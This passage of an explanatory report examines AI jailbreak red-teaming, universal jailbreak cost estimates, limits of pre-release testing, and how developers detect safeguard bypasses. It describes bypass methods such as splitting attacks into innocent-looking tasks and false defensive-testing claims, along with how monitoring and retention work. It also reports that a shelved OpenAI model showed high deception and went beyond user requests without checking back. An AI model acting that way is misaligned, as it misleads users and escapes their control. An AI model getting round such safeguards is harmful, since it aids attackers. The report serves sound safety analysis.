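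| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Experience helped a great deal against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Both kinds of variant did well in the same fields, which suggests that the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more often. An attacker without that experience could have found them by having a computer try more combinations.

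The team also tested some older models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. In biology, it found ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four fields. A developer can apparently protect one subject while leaving the others as exposed as before. Timm and colleagues attribute Anthropic's and OpenAI's strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and argue that other developers could adopt the same published methods.

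### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, which the researchers calculated by dividing what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced. For cyberattacks alone, the average for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

An average of this kind has a weakness. Ten successful variants may all be versions of one idea, and an attacker searching for that idea doesn't have ten separate chances of finding it. An attacker also needs only one jailbreak, but has to be reasonably sure that it is reliable. The researchers therefore made a second estimate for somebody who tries variants in random order, tests each on eight requests, checks the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that works. In simplified form:

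expected cost = price per request × requests per variant × variants tried per success × correction for near-duplicates

In a hypothetical case, each request costs 2 cents and one variant in ten passes the first check. Every variant needs 8 requests, and those that pass need another 95, so the average variant takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests, or 35 cents. If one variant in a hundred is a universal jailbreak, the expected cost of finding one is $35. If only half of the successful variants count as distinct because many are so similar, the expected cost of each distinct jailbreak is $70.

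By this stricter estimate, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in the four fields where random search had found any. The range for Gemini 3.1 Pro was $307 to $581. For Grok 4.5, jailbreaks for cyberattacks were the cheapest by the simple average but the most expensive by the stricter estimate, so the figures for single fields deserve little weight. The models ranked in the same order under both methods.

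Neither method works for a model with no successes, because it would require dividing by zero. The team instead used the statistical rule that if 1,000 random variants all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed. A higher rate would very probably have produced at least one success. The team calculated that a search would cost about $14,200 at that highest plausible rate.

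This is a lower bound. The real cost could be many times greater, or there may be no universal jailbreak among these combinations. The bound also depends on how long the testers searched. By the same rule, 10,000 failures would have supported a bound about ten times as high. FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where its random search also found none. The figure therefore reflects the limit of what this test could measure and can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

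All the estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the labour of building it. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost.

The test also excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly queries a model and adjusts the attack based on its responses. The researchers left these out because repeating such a search for thousands of variants is expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks are especially effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. The omission hardly affects the results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed anyway, but it means the test lacked the attacks most likely to defeat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

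### The universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

Another team, AISI, had already broken GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards before the model launched on 9 July 2026. OpenAI gave AISI several rounds of testing and strengthened the system after each. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks in which the model searched for software flaws and developed exploits on its own. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, and a fellow researcher also write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) that researchers found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

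FAR.AI's zero successes are compatible with AISI's success because FAR.AI prepared its 1,500 variants in advance and sent them to the product as any customer would, while AISI could revise its attacks as it went. OpenAI also showed its testers the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the system that monitors answers, and the classifiers' decisions in real time. An ordinary attacker sees none of this and has to guess which layer blocked a request and why.

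FAR.AI also tested the model later, in the week after launch, when OpenAI had already worked to reproduce and fix the particular jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI nevertheless expected more testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that someone with a collection of well-known tricks will probably fail against GPT-5.6 Sol, but much weaker evidence that a skilled team would fail if it could keep adjusting its attack.

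Similar caution applies to Fable 5, because the alleged jailbreak that preceded its withdrawal in June was too narrow to count in FAR.AI's test.

Jailbreaks have made models give worse answers, as Cunningham and colleagues saw with disguises aimed at Anthropic's first classifiers, but OpenAI's results suggest that this effect can almost disappear. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The protection in this case came from the safeguards, which cut the success rate with the jailbreak to 10.0% at first and to zero after OpenAI made further fixes.

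### Expert time

AISI measures effort in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but that finding them now takes longer for certain models and kinds of request. A UK government press release on those findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

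The increase is uneven. Davies said his team got past the safeguards of some of the latest models at the time of his talk in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours, depending on the company. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that in 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. Jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also often took only hours to develop.

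These times do not show a clear trend. AISI's testers gain experience with each model, and developers have not always given them the same access, so the safeguards could have improved even if the number of hours needed to get past them stayed the same. But several hours is not much for a criminal group or a state, even if it would discourage most individuals.

Using a jailbreak can also take less time than discovering one. After somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the next person may need only the fifteen minutes that FAR.AI spent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a hosted model, the jailbreak works until the developer learns of it and blocks it.

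### Results for current models

Newer models refuse more of these attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training methods for the improvement. Sol's lower refusal rate suggests that its clean result in FAR.AI's test depended a good deal on the classifiers around the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company has trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users it has flagged as potentially high risk, including on some dual-use requests. This makes it harder for an attacker to keep retrying from one account, though someone with a supply of fresh accounts could avoid much of that difficulty.

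Gray Swan tests new models with single prompts and longer conversations, and publishes how likely one attempt is to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The reports from mid-November 2026 include these results.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three rates are low, though Gemini 4 Neon was about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to comply with harmful requests about chemical weapons. The rates are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's figures because Gray Swan counts single successes, and a person who gets one harmful answer may have no method that works on the next question. OpenAI argues that someone developing a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with problems as they arose, so frequent refusals would still slow that person down.

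A model can more easily achieve a low jailbreak success rate if it also refuses harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that takes this into account. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques, and covers areas such as cyberattacks, weapons, self-harm and child safety. A model gains points for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Refusals of harmful requests carry more weight.

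Artificial Analysis tests each model the way a motivated attacker would probably use it. It tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever safeguards the developer has installed, and runs open-weight models on its own computers without separate safety classifiers. Two equally well-trained models could therefore receive different scores if only one is tested through its developer's service.

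## Why testing before release misses what users later find

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Within three days of the launch, the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers got past those safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. The report does not necessarily contradict the testers' finding. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had reached only one borderline behaviour, and as of 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

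Developers call this kind of testing red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. It finds many of them, but it covers only a small part of what people will try once a model is public.

### Who tests, and with what access

The developer's own staff can start testing earliest and see the most. They can attack each version as it comes out of training and read the classifiers' scores as they go. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

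Staff increasingly work with automated attackers, models that write jailbreaks for other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two ways to use them. In the simpler test, attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to break older GPT models, and OpenAI measured how often Astra refused them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so Astra could not do well on them just by having practised against that attacker. A fixed set is useful for checking whether an old weakness has returned after an update, but less useful for finding new ones, because the prompts don't change in response to the model's answers.

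In the harder test, the attackers read Astra's replies and changed their approach over several turns. OpenAI gave them a limited number of attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This better matches how a determined person would attack the model, since that person needs to succeed only once.

Outside testers include contractors and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses. These testers usually see roughly what a customer sees. Government institutes often get more access, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

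Testing before a launch usually takes weeks. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for and fixing weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* (2026). But that total overstates how long anyone tested the finished product. Each round of fixes changes the system slightly, so testers have often had the least time with the version that customers receive.

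### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

A developer needs to test separately what an attacker could do with a model if every safeguard failed and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure its ability. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. A member of the public who asked either model to attack a network might only get refusals.

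To measure the safeguards, testers leave them on and try to get past them. They may also test one layer at a time. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product. The refusal rates from those tests therefore reflect only Astra's training, and an attacker using the product would also have to get past the classifiers.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which FAR.AI published in 2025, argues that developers should report both kinds of result. To illustrate this, the researchers tested four models of the time. They measured knowledge with weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

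| Model | Correct answers on the knowledge test | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 complied at similar rates, but o1 knew much more, so a working jailbreak of o1 would have been more useful to an attacker. GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 but complied at least three times as often. A test that measured only compliance or only knowledge would miss one of these differences. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they had to use mild questions as a substitute. They recommend that government institutes get that access, under strict security.

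The two kinds of test also inform different decisions. Tests of ability help a developer decide how strong the safeguards must be. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests of Astra that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its highest risk level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Tests of the safeguards help a developer decide whether the safeguards are good enough for launch and how wide to make the safety margin.

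### Anthropic's trials of 2025

Early in 2025, Anthropic published the results of two trials of its first classifiers. The results are now old, but they show how much an outcome can depend on the version and the people tested.

In the first, a bug bounty, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning here a single technique that would make the model answer all ten. Over about two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, they were attacking the early prototype, which refused far too much ordinary traffic to be sold, so the result was little evidence of how well a usable product would resist attack.

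Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online for a week in February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it. The demonstration had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

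There is only weak evidence that the public found what the specialists had missed, because the classifier, the questions and the rules all changed between the two trials. Chance could also explain much of the difference. If the prototype had been exactly as weak as its successor, and every participant in both trials had the same independent 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak (the rate seen in the demonstration), the probability that all 183 people in the bounty would fail is (338/339)^183, or about 58%.

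### What zero successes can show

The same reasoning gives a limit on how much any clean result can prove. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts on a model and every one fails. If each attempt had a chance *p* of success, the probability of 3,000 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^3,000. Statisticians usually take the 95% upper limit to be the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

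(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996, rounded up. The shortcut works for any large number of attempts, and FAR.AI used it for its 1,000 random jailbreak variants.

A success rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 successes in a million attempts. Testers who have seen only failures can't tell whether the true rate is that high, much lower, or zero.

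| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts | Expected successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 1 |

Testers would probably miss an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts, but it would succeed about a hundred times in the public's first million attempts. To be confident that an attack works less than once in a million attempts, testers would need to try it about three million times without a success.

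How much this matters depends on what a successful attack gives the attacker. Even a hundred scattered answers about a minor software flaw may do no harm, but anyone who learns of a universal jailbreak can use it.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones are not. If 3,000 attempts consist of 100 variations on each of 30 ideas, and the variations on an idea all succeed or fail together, the testers have made only 30 independent attempts. The upper limit then rises from 0.1% of attempts to about 9.5% of ideas.

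Adaptive attackers violate the assumption more seriously, because their chance of success can rise as they go, sometimes suddenly. An attacker may fail 5,000 times, discover which layer is blocking the request, and then succeed on nearly every attempt. No single value of *p* describes this attacker's chance of success, and an estimate based on the first 3,000 attempts would be badly wrong about the next 3,000.

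OpenAI's test with a budget of attempts avoids part of this problem. It records whether any attempt in the whole series succeeded, so nobody has to estimate this by multiplying the chances of separate attempts. But the result applies only to the attackers in the test. If they are worse than the best humans at learning from a refusal, the model will look safer than it is.

Testing before release can also overstate how often a model fails. Skilled testers target the weakest points they can find, while most users never try to break the model, so a success rate from red-teaming would greatly exaggerate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. OpenAI cautions that it built some of its safety tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

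Anthropic's headline figure for the testing of Fable 5 was "thousands of hours." The formula uses the number of distinct attempts, so hours alone can't give an upper limit on the success rate. The figure does measure effort, and a weakness that skilled testers fail to find in that time is probably not easy to find. But it doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

### What changes when a model is released

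Numbers are only part of the difference between a test and live use.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| People | A limited group, mostly specialists | Anyone with an account, including someone else's |
| Time | Weeks or months, often with a launch date approaching | As long as the model remains in service |
| Motives | Pay, professional interest, prizes | Those, and also ordinary work, amusement, profit and crime |
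| Product | A few set-ups chosen for testing | Apps, programming tools, plugins and other companies' services |
| Version | Candidates that change between rounds | A released model whose safeguards and settings may change again |
| Known techniques | Whatever people have published so far | All of that, plus what they learn about this model |

The variety of users matters as much as their number. A jailbreak specialist may never think to paste in the kind of document that an accountant or a nurse uses every day. Users can also find a weakness by accident, when a safeguard fails on an unusual but innocent task.

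New products can create weaknesses in an unchanged model. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works unattended for long periods gives attackers different openings than a chat window does, and it may have access to files and accounts that the chat window didn't. Testing the model in chat therefore can't fully show how it will behave as an agent.

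Later updates have a similar effect. OpenAI notes in the same document that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions, and may differ from those it published when the models launched. A launch result describes the system on the day of the test, so part of the earlier testing no longer applies when a developer retrains a classifier to block fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic did for biology in August.

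Testers usually report their findings privately to the developer, while attackers can build on one another's work after release. One person can post a technique that partly works, and another can improve it the same day. A jailbreak published for an earlier model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Developers also need real traffic, not just red-teaming, to measure how many harmless requests their classifiers block, because nobody can write a test set that covers everything customers do. Real traffic shows how people combine accounts, share subscriptions or log in with stolen passwords, all of which are hard to imitate in a trial with registered participants.

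But live use is a poor way to learn about the worst outcomes. A developer can't switch off the safeguards for the public, but it can do so in a secure test to find out whether a model could help attack a power grid. Testers also report their successes, and in a well-run test somebody checks every answer. A criminal with a working bypass has every reason to keep quiet, so a month without bad news after a launch may mean that the safeguards held or that their failures went unnoticed.

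### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can limit how many people have a new model while they learn about problems that testing may have missed. In a staged release, they give the model to a small group first and widen access later. If something goes wrong, they have few customers to disappoint and may be able to delay the next stage without suspending anyone's access.

In April 2026, Anthropic shared an earlier Mythos model with selected partners but not the public. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The early period was also meant to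 help businesses defend themselves by addressing vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

The best argument for a stage this short is probably that it gives defenders a head start. It is a weak test of the safeguards, because the developer chooses first users it trusts. They will notice if the model refuses legitimate work or breaks in their software, but they are much less likely to try persistently to get a weapon recipe out of it. A staged release can therefore go smoothly and still leave the safeguards largely untested against the people they are meant to stop.

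Giving a government early access deals with this better, provided that its testers attack the safeguards. After the events of June, Anthropic promised designated US agencies earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. It said it would give the agencies both the models and their safeguards to test, and that its technical staff would work beside them. An executive order signed that month had already called for voluntary early access of up to 30 days. That is short compared with the life of a model, and government testers face the same statistical limits as everyone else. Their advantages are that they have no product to sell and can bring knowledge of real threats, some of it secret.

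### The limited release of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 was the first model for which the US government asked for such a limit before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to give the model only to government-approved partners at first. They wanted the limit while the administration built a system for testing new models.

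OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with the order that had forced Anthropic to take its models offline. OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse only two weeks after that order. Altman told staff that cooperating was the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

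The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Customers outside the approved group had to wait those 13 days for a model they had never used, which is much less disruptive than losing one they had already built into their work. OpenAI still argued that this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default, according to another Quartz report (2026).

When OpenAI released the model after the preview, AISI still expected further testing to find universal jailbreaks like those it had already reported. OpenAI had a fair idea of the remaining risk from testing and decided to accept it.

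### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The *Wall Street Journal* had first reported the news earlier that day. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) and other outlets reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

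OpenAI shelved the model partly because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back for further directions, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

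These are problems of misalignment, and nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra was unusually easy to jailbreak. The case matters here because a test before release led OpenAI to drop the launch on the eve of DevDay, its conference for software developers. Some users soon said they would switch to Anthropic's models. If the company had noticed the same behaviour in November, once the model was in daily use, it would have had to choose between leaving the model running and taking it away from customers.

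Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that after cancelling the release, OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for future versions while it worked on the failings. A smaller model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, came with its own safety document on 26 October, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making it. A company loses money and customers when it holds a model back, and its competitors may use the delay to get ahead. Outsiders also had to take OpenAI's word for what its tests had found and for how safely it would handle the model internally, where its agents had already caused several incidents. A regulator with the power to block releases would face less commercial pressure, but it would still rely on tests like these, with the same gaps,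 and would need people skilled enough to run them.

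## How developers learn that a safeguard has been bypassed

Developers don't find every bypass in testing before release, so they discover some only after the public has started using the model. The evidence may come from the company's records, a researcher, a business partner, a government or a social media post.

### From an alert to an investigation

A developer's own search for bypasses usually starts with its classifiers, which record the requests they block. The developer can review these alerts later, but people could not read them all. If a service handled 100 million requests a day and flagged 0.05% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers refused real traffic, it would produce 50,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 520 people working eight-hour days, and most of the alerts would probably be false.

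Automated systems therefore do most of the sorting, and they look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small changes to the same prompt hundreds of times until one gets through. Several hundred such requests from the same account in an afternoon are recognizable as an attack, even though any one of them might pass for a clumsy question.

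An attacker can also split the work among several accounts, so the developer tries to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker. Shared payment details or the same unusual text sent from each account could link them.

Human reviewers see only a small share of conversations. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations that the company stores for business customers under its rules for Fable 5. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The reviewers then have to judge whether the conversation is a false alarm, one person acting alone, or part of a larger operation.

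### Why a successful bypass may leave no alert

Classifiers block the jailbreaks they detect, so a jailbreak that works has usually got past the system that would have alerted the developer.

The developer may still notice the failed attempts that came before a success. In Gray Swan's contests, 2.8% of messages succeeded, or about 35 failures for each success, and that many failures from a single account would be conspicuous. But a jailbreak copied from a forum may work on the first try, leaving no earlier failures to notice. An attacker can also practise on an open-weight model, where the developer can't see the attempts, and switch to the hosted model only when the technique seems ready.

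Bypasses of the access rules can be even harder to detect. A criminal who logs in with an approved security team's stolen password may set off few alerts, and the only sign may be a change in how the account is used.

Once a developer learns of a bypass technique, it can search stored conversations from the previous weeks for other people who used it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave new jailbreaks as one reason for keeping this data, and said the records would also help it find and reduce false positives.

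### What Anthropic keeps, and who can read it

The 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 covers both prompts and answers. It also applies to Mythos 5 and later versions of both models. The rule affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing (zero data retention), but not people with ordinary Claude subscriptions, whose conversations the company already stored. Anthropic says it uses this data only for safety work and does not train models on it. When a customer uses a model through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the data stays within that service.

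The system automatically deletes the records after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Anthropic's terms for these models also allow it to keep data that is part of a safety investigation. An attacker could still exploit the 30-day limit by working slowly. If someone spreads a project evenly over three months without setting off an alert, no more than about a third of the project's records will be in storage at any time.

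Under its older zero data retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the classifiers' results. It could therefore learn, for example, that an account had set off forty alerts in a week, but it could not read what the user had asked.

The loss of privacy mainly affects businesses with confidential material. Prompts from a law firm may contain privileged advice, and those from a drug company may contain safety reports that only certain trained staff are allowed to see. A business may also have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts before it can let another company hold such data. In early September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the records themselves. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called it a reversal, less than three months after the retention rule took effect.

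OpenAI had previewed its own answer, Private Safety Processing, about two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that compare related conversations without letting the company's staff read them. Staff learn only what kind of activity the system found and how serious it seemed. The exception is suspected images of child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for people to check because US law requires companies to report them.

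| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who can read a flagged one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff, who may share it with OpenAI |
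| Zero data retention alone | Nowhere, once the system has processed the request | Nobody |

The two newer systems differ in who acts on a warning. OpenAI can use the signal it receives to decide whether to take action against an account, and the customer can appeal. Anthropic sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff handle them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm that chooses Anthropic's system will have to staff the alert queue itself.

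Anthropic's arrangement works well when a password has been stolen, because the customer wants to catch the thief and knows what its employees normally do. It would work much less well if the wrongdoer were the customer or the employee who reads the alerts. With OpenAI's system, someone outside the customer's company would at least know that there had been a warning, but a category and a severity score would be little help in judging a customer's claim that the work was legitimate.

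### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a developer found a bypass through its own monitoring. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

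The group had tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got past Claude's refusals by dividing the attacks into small tasks that looked innocent and by claiming to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the campaign, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

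At the peak, the attackers' software sent thousands of requests, often several a second. This volume made the campaign efficient, but no person could type that fast. The campaign would therefore have been easier to spot in usage records than a single hacker asking Claude the same questions by hand over a month.

Anthropic's investigation took ten days. Staff mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, informed affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The threat intelligence team used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. Afterwards the company trained better classifiers for malicious activity and began work on new ways to detect attacks spread over many accounts. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after the first signs of the operation.

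A few of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic detected the campaign. Two fairly simple disguises had defeated the safeguards that operate during a conversation, and later analysis of many requests revealed the campaign. This is good evidence for keeping records, but Anthropic had reasons to publicise its success, and outsiders cannot examine the data. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, though it suspects that attackers use other leading models in much the same way.

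### Threat reports

Anthropic publishes collections of such cases. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that some had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

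Anthropic had issued its previous reports in March, August and November 2025. The next came ten months later, in September 2026, so the public may not have heard until then about an operation that the company stopped in December.

These reports can't show how often bypasses happen. They include attempts that the safeguards blocked as well as some that got through. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, for example, describes attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons, which the company says it stopped. The reports also leave out anyone the developer didn't notice. A longer list of cases next year could mean more misuse, better detection or a larger team.

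### Reports from outside

Developers learn of some weaknesses from people they pay or invite to test their models. Before Fable 5's launch, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one during a brief first period of testing, according to Anthropic.

Business partners also test models. Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, produced the report on Fable 5 that preceded the June suspension. Once the US government knew of the report, Anthropic could no longer handle the problem privately and on its own schedule. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to show them its threat reports before publication.

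Other people find a bypass by accident or look for one uninvited. How they can report it depends on the company. This table lists the main channels that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described in August 2026.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Confidentiality agreement, which still applies after a fix |
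| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No payment; researchers may publish after agreeing the timing |
| OpenAI's bounty | Accepted applicants | Jailbreaks related to the same weapons | Confidentiality agreement |
| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | Individual answers | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety address | Anyone | Problems with the model | No stated process |

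Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the events of June on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Participants do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may report the same technique to other developers whose models it affects. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor the most important channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day.

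The weapons bounty is much more restrictive. Anthropic requires everyone who joins to sign an agreement and forbids them to reveal jailbreaks, even ones it has already fixed, without its consent. For ordinary flaws in its software, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they agree the timing with the company.

Journalists can also reveal a bypass. In July 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) described how a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of such a tool don't need to know how to jailbreak a model, so one jailbreak may appear in many people's traffic. This makes the jailbreak more harmful, but perhaps also easier for the model's developer to detect.

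### Pliny the Liberator and Fable 5

Public posts are the quickest of these routes and often the hardest to assess. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed on X to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* recounts that Pliny said a method using several AI agents had obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny published screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

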